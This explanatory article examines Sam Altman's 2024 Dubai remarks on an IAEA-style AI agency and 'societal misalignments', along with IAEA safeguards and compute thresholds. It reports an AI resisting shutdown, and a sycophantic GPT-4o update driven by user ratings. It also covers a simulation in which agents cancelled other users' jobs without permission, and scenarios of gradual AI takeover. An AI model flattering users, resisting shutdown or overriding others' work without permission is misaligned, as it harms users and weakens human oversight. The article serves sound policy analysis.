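# Sam Altman at the 2024 World Governments Summit: an IAEA for AI, "societal misalignments" and the UAE as a testing ground

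## What Altman said in Dubai in February 2024

On 13 February 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke by video link to the World Governments Summit, a yearly meeting of governments and companies in Dubai, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). He spoke for about twenty minutes, and the press picked up three of his remarks. He suggested a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a regulator relaxes its rules for a limited, supervised trial and learns from the result. He said the most powerful AI would need a global system of oversight, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. He also said that "very subtle societal misalignments" interested him more than killer robots.

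Altman ran the startup accelerator Y Combinator until 2019. OpenAI, which he co-founded in San Francisco in 2015, became famous in November 2022 when it released the chatbot ChatGPT. His interviewer was Omar Al Olama, the UAE's Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence. The World Governments Summit's *A Conversation with the Founder of ChatGPT* describes Al Olama as the first person in the world to hold such a post. The summit's page *Sam Altman* (2024) lists the session in the Plenary Hall from 09:00 to 09:20.

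The word "misalignment" comes from AI research, where a misaligned system is one that does not do what its developers or users intend. Alignment is the work of preventing this. Altman also spoke of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds them. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short policy post by Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, defines superintelligence as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". On stage Altman did not separate the two, so it is somewhat unclear when his proposed oversight would begin, since AGI would presumably come first.

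The fullest record of the session is a machine-made transcript of the video that the Indian business channel ET Now posted as *Societal Misalignments Worse Than Killer Robots?* (2024), though it has faults. Al Olama opened with a joke about raising $7 trillion, a dig at reports that Altman wanted such a sum for chip factories, and the transcript then attributes to Altman the line about how "audacious" people in the news can be. *AI poised to change world 'like mobile phones did'* (Combs, 2024) attributes that line to Al Olama, which must be right, because the same speaker goes on to introduce the topics of the interview. But the transcript's important passages closely match the longer quotations that the Associated Press (AP) and Bloomberg printed the same day.

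### Minister for a day

The first nine minutes covered the benefits of AI. Altman compared the models of the time to the first mobile phones with black-and-white screens and praised governments that were trying the technology out. He said the important thing about GPT-5, which OpenAI was then building, was that it would be smarter. Al Olama then brought up *Freaky Friday*, a film in which two people swap bodies, and asked Altman to imagine waking up as the UAE's AI minister with one regulatory decision to make.

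Altman called this a curveball. He said he would "create more of a regulatory sandbox where people could experiment with this technology", see what made sense and what went wrong, and only then "write the regulation around that", because it is "very hard to get all of the regulatory ideas right in a vacuum". *OpenAI's Altman reveals deepest AI fears, hopes to UAE audience* (van Zyl, 2024), in Gulf Business, printed the answer at length and almost unchanged.

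Al Olama said the UAE already ran such a platform, called RegLab, which tests new technologies under temporary licences. But it "hasn't proliferated yet to be truly global", he said, and he wanted to take it further with a use case specific to AI.

Bloomberg's report merged the two men's contributions. *Sam Altman says the UAE could become a 'regulatory sandbox' for AI* (Newman, 2024) reported Altman as saying that the UAE could serve as the world's sandbox and later spearhead global rules. The Circuit's *Sam Altman* (2024) gives the same account. In the transcript, however, Altman was playing a minister choosing a policy for one country, and Al Olama was the one who wanted to make the scheme global. The Khaleej Times report, *Dubai* (Abdulla, 2024), also attributes that wish to Al Olama. Two days later, Bloomberg's *UAE Backs Sam Altman's Idea to Turn Itself Into AI Testing Ground* (2024),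 which the summit reposted on its website, reported that Al Olama credited Altman with believing that the UAE could become the "hub for pragmatic regulation". That phrase is not in the transcript, but Altman may have used it in private, since Al Olama mentioned on stage that they had met a few weeks earlier.

### The second answer

Altman asked, "Can I change my answer?" when he heard about RegLab. He still liked the sandbox, and he expected countries to try many different approaches to regulation, which he thought was good. But he said the world would need "at some point some sort of global system" for the most powerful AI, because its effects would also be global. He described the IAEA as "the example that I've given in the past".

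Altman said little about what an IAEA for AI would do. He mostly asked what auditing and "what sort of safety measures do we want in place" before anyone can deploy "a super intelligence or, you know, however you want to call an AGI". He said the UAE was "so well set up to be a leader in the discussions around that", but did not explain why. If he had one day in office, he said, he would host a one-day conference for leaders from around the world to brainstorm, to which Al Olama replied, "Consider it done."

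Altman's wording became firmer in print. Gokulan (2024), in *WGS 2024*, the Gulf News report, quotes him as saying that establishing audits and safety measures before deployment "is crucial", but in the transcript he asks which ones people want. The Brew News' *OpenAI CEO urges global AI oversight, invites UAE to lead discussions* (2024) has the same polished sentences word for word, so they were probably edited before either outlet got them, perhaps in a press release. Combs's version in The National inserts a bracketed subject, so that the watchdog itself would "decide" what has to be in place. This changes the substance, because Altman had left open who would set the requirements, and an agency that writes safety rules differs from one that checks compliance with rules that governments have agreed. The Circuit describes the UAE as leading the "formation" of a watchdog, but Altman spoke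 of leading discussions.

Al Olama next asked whether the efforts of the United Nations, the G20 and the G7 were effective. Altman replied that the world was "still in the stage of a lot of discussion", which he thought healthy for now, but that within a few years it would have to move towards "an action plan with real buy-in around the world". Asked what that would take, he said, "I honestly don't think that is for OpenAI to say." OpenAI and others had contributed ideas, he said, but world leaders would have to come together, and the plan was "not for us to set".

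Altman said that the decision on regulation belonged to somebody else. AP's *OpenAI CEO warns that 'societal misalignments' could make artificial intelligence dangerous* (Gambrell, 2024) conveys this fairly, paraphrasing him as saying that the industry should not be in the driver's seat when it comes to regulation. In Gulf News, the same answer begins with Altman saying that it is "challenging" to elaborate, which would lead a reader to think that he did not know what to propose.

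### What he had proposed in 2023

He did have proposals, and nine months earlier he had given them to the US Senate in some detail. Hendrix published a rush transcript of the hearing of 16 May 2023 as *Transcript* (2023). Senator John Kennedy asked each witness what they would do as "queen or king for a day", nearly the question that Al Olama would put in Dubai, and Altman's answer had three parts:

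- a new agency that licenses any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and can take the licence away;
- a set of safety tests that a model must pass before release, for instance on whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers;
- audits by independent experts, separate from both the company and the agency.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the line would fall. Altman said the easiest way to draw it was by the amount of computing power that goes into a model, though the threshold would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred to draw it by what a model can do, such as influencing people's behaviour or beliefs, or helping to create new biological agents.

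Those proposals were for an American agency. When Senator Dick Durbin objected that a US regulator could do nothing about AI from abroad, Altman admitted that calling for a global body "sounds naive", but pointed to the IAEA as precedent. He argued that it might work because few companies make the chips that advanced AI requires, and the United States has power over them, so it could set standards that other countries would need to join. Altman was more cautious in his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023). He asked the government to consider licensing or registration for models above a "crucial threshold of capabilities", but internationally only to examine "potential intergovernmental oversight mechanisms", without naming a precedent for them.

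*Governance of superintelligence* came six days after the hearing and is by far the fullest version of the idea. It says the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence efforts. Any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power, would come under an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers meet safety standards, and restrict how widely a system is deployed and how securely its owner must hold it. Tracking computing power and energy use would help it find the projects. Companies could start by adopting parts of the regime voluntarily, and individual countries could then put it into law. Projects below the threshold would not face licences or audits of this kind. The paper also proposes that the agency concentrate on existential risk and leave matters such as what an AI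 may say to each country.

Altman had already raised the idea in the UAE. Euronews' *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for an international agency* (2023), an AP story from that June, reports that on a visit to Abu Dhabi he cited the IAEA as an example of the world putting guard rails around a very dangerous technology, and said he hoped "this place can play a real role". Fortune's *What Sam Altman said about AI the day before OpenAI ousted him* (2023) reports that in November, just before the board briefly removed him, he was still saying that current models did not need heavy regulation, but that "collective global supervision" might make sense once a model could match the output of a whole company, then a country, then the world.

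Altman had already proposed the agency before February 2024, and the Dubai version was the least detailed, with no threshold, licence or inspectors. The conference and the firmer role for the host country were new. In Washington he had said that the United States should lead and "do things first", and his written statement tied American leadership to democratic values. In Dubai he offered the lead in the discussions to the UAE, which Gambrell describes as an autocratic federation with tightly controlled speech. The two positions are compatible, since hosting a debate requires much less than setting standards through control of the chip supply, but he presented each audience's own country as a natural place to begin.

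Altman has since returned to the IAEA comparison. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) quotes him saying that the world may need "something like an IAEA", and according to SiliconANGLE (2026) he cited the agency again in a written proposal in July 2026. He also echoed his "not for us to set" remark in June 2026, when he told G7 leaders not to cede their responsibilities "to AI labs like mine", according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026).

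### The remark about misalignments

The line that made AP's headline came about five minutes after the IAEA answer, when Al Olama asked Altman for one thing that kept him up at night and one that kept him going in the morning. By then they had discussed advice for poorer countries and which models OpenAI might release openly.

Altman said the first was easy: "It's all of the sci-fi stuff." Science fiction writers, he said, had spent decades inventing ways for AI to go wrong, most of which he found comical, though a few were easy to imagine. He was "not that interested" in scenarios with killer robots walking on the street. He was "much more interested in the very subtle societal misalignments", in which AI is in everyday use and does terrible damage "through no particular ill intention". AP's quotation and the transcript differ here only in filler words and in whether the robots walk "on"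 or "down" the street.

Gambrell opens by writing that the misalignments keep Altman awake. That is a reasonable compression, although Altman's literal answer was science fiction in general. Other outlets strayed further from his words. ET Now's description of its video has him saying that societal misalignments are "more dangerous" than killer robots, and van Zyl writes that Altman does not believe killer robots will walk our streets. Altman said neither. Being more interested in one danger than another does not mean thinking it larger or more likely, and eight months earlier in Abu Dhabi he had said, "We face existential risk." Zawya's *Chat GPT transformative for education, Sam Altman tells WGS in Dubai* attributes the misalignment to a "slight miscalculation", a cause Altman never mentioned.

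The most consequential addition is in Abdulla's Khaleej Times report, where Altman worries about things going horribly wrong "if AI is not regulated". That condition is not in the transcript, and it turns his warning into an argument for the agency. Altman did not connect the two, and his earlier writing suggests that the agency would be poorly suited to the harms he warned about. The authority proposed in *Governance of superintelligence* would deal with existential risk from systems above a high threshold. A subtle harm from everyday AI use could fall outside its remit because it may be neither existential nor caused by such a system.

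Altman then turned immediately to optimism, saying he woke up with energy every day because he believed things would go "tremendously right". He asked the audience to imagine everyone on Earth having the resources of a company of hundreds of thousands of competent people, with many AI programmers, lawyers, marketers and strategists. The previous November, he had given a very similar capability, AI that could do the work of a whole company, as his example of when the world might want to start supervising AI.

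Al Olama's last question was what to tell teenagers who feared for their jobs. Altman said they were "unbelievably lucky". He gave no example of a societal misalignment during the session, and nobody asked him for one.

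## How AI could harm a society without anyone intending it

Altman came closer to giving an example that spring, in a talk at Stanford University that Stanford eCorner published as *The Possibilities of AI* (2024). The lecturer Ravi Belani asked whether the biggest danger from AGI would be a cataclysm or something "more subtle and pernicious", like the attention problems he blamed on TikTok. Altman said the subtle dangers concerned him more because "we're more likely to overlook those", though he did not want to minimise the others. Asked to name one, he joked that a danger he could name would no longer be an unknown unknown, then said he worried that society might not adapt as fast as the technology changes.

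Altman gave a similar answer on 7 May 2024 in a webinar at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. According to the transcript, Brookings' *Shifting Geopolitics in the Age of AI* (2024), the speed and size of the economic change worried him most, and he feared that people had stopped taking it seriously because GPT-4 had no huge visible effect on the economy. He also found one-to-one persuasion by AI scarier than mass disinformation, but he was talking about deliberate attempts to sway elections. Later that month, an interviewer asked him what the first big bad thing AI did would be, and he named cybersecurity, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024).

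### "Accidentally take over the world"

Altman explained himself much more fully on 22 July 2025, at a Federal Reserve conference on bank capital. Rob Blackwell of the financial company IntraFi asked him, as Al Olama had, what kept him up at night. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), Altman lists three dangers. The first is that an adversary might get superintelligence first and attack before anyone else could defend themselves. The second is that an AI might refuse to let people turn it off. He called this loss of control and said it concerned him less than the adversary. The third is that "the models kind of accidentally take over the world".

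In this last case the models "never wake up". People come to depend on systems smarter than themselves that they cannot really understand, and society moves in a strange direction "without a drop of malevolence from anyone". He did not repeat the phrase "societal misalignments", but he probably meant the same danger, since he had used the similar phrase "no particular ill intention" in Dubai.

Altman said that some young people tell ChatGPT everything and do whatever it advises, which felt "bad and dangerous" to him even if the advice was excellent. He said that in the future, a US president might be unable to do better than follow the recommendations of a "ChatGPT-7" that nobody understands, or he himself might let it run OpenAI. He added that each handover might be right on its own, but together they would move much of society's decision-making to a system that people do not fully understand.

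Three months later he was treating one of those handovers as a goal. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he told the economist Tyler Cowen "shame on me" if OpenAI did not become the first big company with an AI chief executive. He had already said that a single handover could be sensible, so he was not quite contradicting himself, but his remark shows how the process could happen even when the people involved have seen the danger.

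In the same conversation Altman described another way the accident could happen. If the whole world talks to one model, and the model keeps learning from the world, "it just subtly convinces you of something", with no intention behind it. A month earlier he had put more emphasis on his own staff's decisions. *I haven’t had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson he lost sleep over "very small decisions" about a model's behaviour, because they probably affect hundreds of millions of people. He gave the harmless example of ChatGPT's frequent use of em dashes, which had spread into human writing.

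### A possible mechanism

Altman did not set these ideas out in order, but they fit together into a process with five steps:

1. A model has a slight lean. It flatters people a little too much, say, or tends to recommend one kind of choice.
2. Hundreds of millions of people use that model, so the lean pushes all of them in the same direction.
3. They rely on it for more of their decisions and check its advice less.
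4. Their reactions shape the next model, through the data and ratings that go into training and through the company's decisions about what to sell.
5. Nobody sees the whole pattern, because each conversation looks harmless.

Sharing one model matters because people's errors normally cancel out to some extent. If a million people ask different friends for advice, some friends will be too cautious and others too bold, but if they all ask the same model, they get the same bias. Its effect could also be too small to notice in a test. If the bias changed the mind of one user in a thousand, a trial with 2,000 people would contain about two such cases, which the researchers could easily miss, but among 800 million users there would be 800,000.

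There is good evidence that a model can develop a tendency by accident, and that users' reactions can cause it. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, none of which the company had intended. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. One cause, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), was that OpenAI had given too much weight in training to users' "thumbs up" ratings. OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" in a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025).

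But the same episode counts against the last step. OpenAI saw the problem and acted within three days, because the change was sudden and large enough for users to complain about. A weaker tendency that grew over several versions might have lasted longer, though this case doesn't show how much longer.

The evidence on reliance is weaker. Altman called it "a really common thing with young people" but gave no figure. A partial example came in August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and users protested against the new model's cooler tone. One said they had lost their "only friend overnight" (Fortune, 2025), and Altman brought GPT-4o back within days. So people's attachment to a model changed what the company offered, although these users knew what they were asking for.

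None of this is evidence that a model's lean has completed the loop and changed a society. To test this, researchers would have to give similar groups of people models with different leans, follow the groups for months, and check whether the groups' reactions made the next model lean further.

### Counting users in distress

OpenAI's figures on users in distress illustrate how small shares become large numbers. The company published them on 27 October 2025 in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, and The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* did the multiplication:

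| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. For suicide, OpenAI counted only conversations with "explicit indicators", according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

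The table does not show that ChatGPT caused any of this distress. In any group of 800 million people, some will be in crisis in a given week, and people in crisis may be more likely than others to look for something to talk to. To find an effect, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who do not use ChatGPT, or follow the same people from before they started using it.

Rare conditions are also hard to count. If a detector wrongly flagged one healthy user in a thousand, it would produce about 800,000 false cases, more than the total estimate for psychosis and mania. OpenAI calls the numbers rough. They could also be too low, since a person can be in serious trouble without typing anything that reveals it.

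Altman made a similar calculation for Carlson. He said about 15,000 people take their own lives each week, so if a tenth of them use ChatGPT, about 1,500 may have talked to it first. (The World Health Organization's figure of 720,000 a year, which Roytburg gives, comes to slightly under 14,000 a week.) He concluded that "we probably didn't save their lives". Here he describes a missed chance to help, which is a more careful claim than saying the chatbot drove them to suicide.

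Altman told Cowen that chatbot-induced psychosis was "a very tiny thing, but not a zero thing" and that OpenAI could deal with the clear cases. He was more worried about a small effect on everybody else, which would not show up in a count of people in crisis.

### Earlier accounts

Others had described unintended harm of this kind in more detail years before the Dubai summit. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, two researchers on AI governance, argued in a 2019 essay that people sort AI risks too neatly into accidents and misuse, which both focus attention on the person or machine that directly caused the harm. They added a third category, structural risk, in which a technology changes the situation and incentives that everyone faces. For instance, if AI made it easier to find an enemy's hidden nuclear missiles, both sides might feel pressure to strike first, even though no system had failed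 and nobody had misused one.

Altman gave a milder example at the Federal Reserve, where he said someone had told him that without AI "the risk is that we don't continue to exist as a business". A bank in that position adopts AI whether or not its managers think the whole industry should.

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, published "What failure looks like" the same year. In the first of its two scenarios, AI makes people much better at pursuing goals they can measure, and these goals gradually displace what people actually want. For example, companies maximise reported satisfaction, although their customers want good lives. The GPT-4o update closely fits this account, because a thumbs-up is easy to count but only loosely related to good advice. Christiano therefore explains where a harmful tendency would come from, which Altman mostly does not.

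Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI can fill those roles, institutions lose a reason to look after humans, and human influence could erode until the loss is permanent. This could happen without a hostile AI or a sudden leap in capability. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event.

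The important difference between the two accounts is whether people keep their bargaining power. Altman describes a society that could drift because everyone takes the same advice, even if people keep their jobs and votes. Kulveit and colleagues describe one where people might see exactly what was happening but have no means left to stop it.

### An experiment with many agents

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) show a small version of structural harm. They studied AI agents, models that carry out tasks for a user, in settings where several users need the same scarce resource. They built 77 scenarios of four kinds, in which the agents shared a computing budget too small for every job, a full clinic calendar, a queue for adding code to a project before a deadline, or a group order or booking. In each scenario, they compared a coordinator, a single agent serving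 every user, with a team in which each user had their own agent.

The teams whose agents could message each other did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. On the computing budget, the coordinator running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for the team that could communicate and 7% for a team that could not. With group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often.

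As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Some OpenAI and Qwen models repeatedly cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking. In the clinic, when facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams failed to book some urgent patients in time. In 80% of those cases, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end. This suggests that the fifth step above needs correcting, because even someone who sees the whole picture may not act on it.

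These were simulations that the researchers designed to create conflicts. The harm was also avoidable. Stricter booking instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams in the clinic from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's 84.3%. But someone has to write such instructions, and Paliskara and colleagues point out that nobody can count on that in workspaces that many people share. The most obvious alternative is to let a single agent serve everyone, which brings back Altman's worry about a whole society relying on one system.

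Shen, Zhu and colleagues report a related problem in teams of agents that do share a goal. Even when developers have trained each agent to be aligned, the team can carry out unethical or illegal tasks.

### Objections

Nagpaul (2024) covered the Dubai remark for Fortune the same day, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ‘very subtle societal misalignments’ with AI*, and quoted no critic of it. Most of the people whose views are relevant to the remark were discussing later or broader versions of the idea.

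The warning Altman gave in Dubai is too vague to test. Almost any bad development in a society that uses AI would fit it, as he half conceded when he joked at Stanford about unknown unknowns. Later versions of the warning are better because researchers can measure whether a model leans one way, whether people defer to it and whether their ratings make it lean further.

Cowen doubts that the persuasion would work. As a professor he finds people "pretty hard to persuade, actually", and he told Altman that he worried about this less than many of his friends in AI did. Altman replied, "I hope you're right." Cowen's point is a serious objection to the idea that a model could change people's beliefs around the world without their noticing. It is a weaker objection to the Federal Reserve version, where a president follows advice because it keeps turning out well and doesn't need to be persuaded.

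*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues', and identifies their shared assumption that AI progress will continue without interruption. Altman's example of the president also depends on this assumption, but his example of young people handing their decisions to ChatGPT does not, since he said it was already happening.

One could also object that talk of subtle harms plays down loss of control. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about sudden AI takeovers long before the summit, see a powerful system with the wrong goals as the central danger, a view that makes Altman's lack of interest in killer robots look complacent. He did call loss of control "a very grave concern" at the Federal Reserve, but ranked it below misuse. Subtle harms and loss of control may also compound each other, because a society that already leaves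 its decisions to AI would find it harder to notice a hostile system or switch it off.

A 2025 commentary in The Washington Times argued that the accidental takeover Altman described might already have begun, and cited the Swedish prime minister's use of ChatGPT. That is weak evidence, since a person can consult a chatbot without obeying it. At Brookings, Valerie Wirtschafter asked Altman how regulation should balance present risks against those from AGI. He said regulation had to address both and that it was "a real mistake" for either camp to dismiss the other. Minutes earlier, though, he had said that he followed catastrophic risk most closely in the debate over legislation.

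The objection about responsibility is harder to answer. The phrase "through no particular ill intention" leaves out that a company chose how to train the model and when to release it. Courts routinely hold companies liable for carelessness without proof of malice, so a company can be at fault for harm it didn't intend. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI in 2025, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged him. When Carlson pressed Altman on who decides how ChatGPT behaves, Altman said, "The person you should hold accountable is me."

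## How an international agency modelled on the IAEA would work

The agency that Altman suggested in Dubai would let outsiders check companies such as his own. His example, the IAEA, has a narrower role than people often assume. It checks whether states are keeping their promise to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, while national regulators license power stations and decide whether a reactor is safe enough to start.

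### How the IAEA checks a state

States make that promise in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970. Each member without nuclear weapons pledges not to acquire them and must sign an agreement that lets the IAEA verify this. According to the Arms Control Association, an American research group, the treaty does not require such agreements from the five nuclear powers it recognises: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have volunteered some civilian sites for inspection.

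The state then declares what nuclear material it has, and where. Inspectors compare the declaration with the plant's records and with what they find there. The IAEA's 2024 safeguards brochure likens this to auditing a bank. Inspectors count and weigh items, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched the material. Inspectors also wipe surfaces to collect dust, because traces of uranium or plutonium can reveal work that the state did not declare.

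The accounting comes down to one sum:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg. It should have 90 kg left. If inspectors find only 82 kg, the missing 8 kg is what the IAEA's safeguards glossary calls a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, a significant quantity is the amount that contains 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. Critics say a skilled designer would need much less.

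The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts, and plans its checks accordingly. Plutonium metal would take seven to ten days, and plutonium still inside used reactor fuel one to three months.

If a state breaks its agreement, the IAEA's board of member states can report it to the UN Security Council. The board reported Iran in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years, because Iran had not cooperated with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). The vote was 23 to 3 with eight abstentions (Al-Monitor, 2026). Russia and China voted against, and either can veto action in the Security Council. The board had already found Iran in breach in June 2025, 15 months before the referral, in a resolution published by the UK government (2025).

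Until 1991, inspectors mostly checked what states chose to declare. That year they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, part of it hidden within its declared nuclear programme. The board responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. By mid-2024, 142 states had one in force. The whole safeguards system is fairly cheap, and in 2023 it employed 848 people and cost about €190 million.

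### The same steps for AI

An AI agency could copy each of these steps:

| Step | IAEA | AI agency |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | A treaty, and an agreement with each state | A new treaty on the most powerful AI |
| Declaration | Nuclear material and plant designs | Large data centres, stocks of AI chips, planned training runs |
| Measurement | Weight, radiation, laboratory samples | Operations used in training, results of capability tests |
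| Inspection | Visits, seals, cameras, dust samples | Visits, records from the chips, tests inside the company |
| Enforcement | Report to the Security Council | The same, or a halt to chip sales |

Some of what the AI column describes is starting to exist on a voluntary basis. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with about as much access as its own risk assessment teams, to verify safety practices and report incidents. These evaluators would resemble resident inspectors, except that Anthropic invites them and could presumably ask them to leave.

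Enforcement could be stronger than in the nuclear case. If the United States used the power over chip makers that Altman described to the Senate, a country that broke the rules might lose its supply of chips. But this would have little effect on a country that already had enough chips, and none on the United States.

### Where the comparison fails

The accounting sum works because plutonium can only be in one place at a time. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copies the file leaves the original behind, so the sum would show nothing missing. A trillion weights stored at one byte each would fit on a portable drive. A state needs weeks or months to turn its nuclear material into a bomb, but a copied model works as soon as someone loads it onto suitable chips.

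For this reason, most serious proposals rely on counting chips, which are physical objects, and on trying to catch a dangerous model while a company is training it. They offer much less protection once the weights have leaked or the developer has published them.

Private firms run many nuclear plants, and the IAEA inspects these plants under agreements with governments. An AI treaty could work the same way. I therefore find less force than there first seems to be in another common objection, that the IAEA deals with states while companies build most advanced AI.

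Getting the necessary governments to sign a treaty would be harder. No such treaty exists for AI, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gained members partly by exempting the states that already had nuclear weapons. An AI agency that exempted the leading powers would miss most of what it was meant to monitor, because the most capable models come from the United States and China. Both countries would have to accept inspections on their own soil that neither has to accept for its nuclear weapons.

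An AI model's capabilities are also hard to measure. A laboratory can weigh plutonium, but a test of a model shows only what the model did on that test. Better instructions or tools may later bring out abilities that the testers missed.

### A trigger of 10²⁶ operations

The agency would need its own version of the significant quantity, a threshold above which it would inspect a project. The measure usually proposed is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked, set its main reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses the same number.

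By December 2026, the threshold of 10²⁶ operations was already too high. Anthropic's chief science officer writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year used fewer operations than this, including some that advanced the frontier. An agency using that threshold would not have inspected those models.

A rough calculation shows how a large model can stay below the line. Training takes about six operations for each weight and each token, or fragment of text, that the model learns from. A model with 400 billion weights that learns from 40 trillion tokens therefore needs

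6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations,

just under the limit. Better methods make the problem worse every year. If developers could get the same result with a third of the operations each year, a capability that needed 10²⁶ at first would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later.

The agency could lower the threshold to 10²⁵ operations, but it would then have to find more sites, including smaller ones. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training. At that speed, 10²⁶ operations would require about 29,000 chips running for 100 days, while 10²⁵ would require about 2,900.

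LessWrong user backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* that Kaplan's figure was "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on checking compute. Some of these plans would let researchers freely publish better training methods, on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster of chips large enough to use them dangerously. That assumption fails if much smaller clusters are enough. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan had written about "most" Claude models, so the largest may still have gone over 10²⁶. That correction is fair, but a rule triggered only by a company's largest model is still a poor safeguard.

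One solution is to count all of a company's computing, however small the individual training runs. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing work and publish the share that goes into making models more capable. In their example, this share is 66% without a slowdown and 20% with one. They concede that the basic method could not verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat during one, but argue that extra auditing could cut the error to about 6%.

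Even that may be too much. If the 6% refers to a company's total computing power, a company with 500,000 chips like the H100 could hide 30,000 of them, enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months.

### Supporters and doubters

UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in June 2023 that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. That same month Ian Stewart, a specialist in nuclear non-proliferation, argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the IAEA might not be the best model for regulating AI. I think the best reason to agree with him is that AI models are easy to copy.

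Other analysts have kept outside checks but changed how they would work. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that AI chips save occasional snapshots of the weights they are training. The developer would later hand over a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to see whether the results matched the snapshots. This answers the objection that nobody can see what happens inside a data centre, though inspectors would still have to know where the chips were and which runs were worth checking.

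Robert Trager and colleagues, also in 2023, proposed a system modelled on civil aviation. An international body would certify each country's regulation rather than inspect every company, and members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries. I think this design is more realistic because it gives governments a commercial reason to join and leaves licensing to national regulators, though it still depends on the largest markets taking part.

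A UN advisory body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The report proposed an international scientific panel and regular talks between governments, but did not recommend an agency at that stage. The General Assembly set up both the panel and the talks in 2025. The report left open the possibility of a stronger institution with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious.

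### From licences to shared standards

Altman loosened the comparison within six months of the Dubai summit. In July 2024 he wrote a Washington Post article about making sure that "democratic AI" prevails over "authoritarian AI", as Ma (2024) reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*. He described something like the IAEA as only one possible model. The alternatives included ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet addresses, which has no inspectors like the IAEA's. The article's theme is also hard to reconcile with an IAEA, whose main use is to let rivals check on each other.

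Altman cited the IAEA again in New Delhi in February 2026 and once more that July, but OpenAI's detailed plans were moving away from an authority with the power to refuse approval. In June 2026 the company published a blueprint for American law that would require the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, to evaluate the most capable ones. Unlike the licensing agency Altman had proposed to the Senate, CAISI would have a role "not to approve or block deployments", according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

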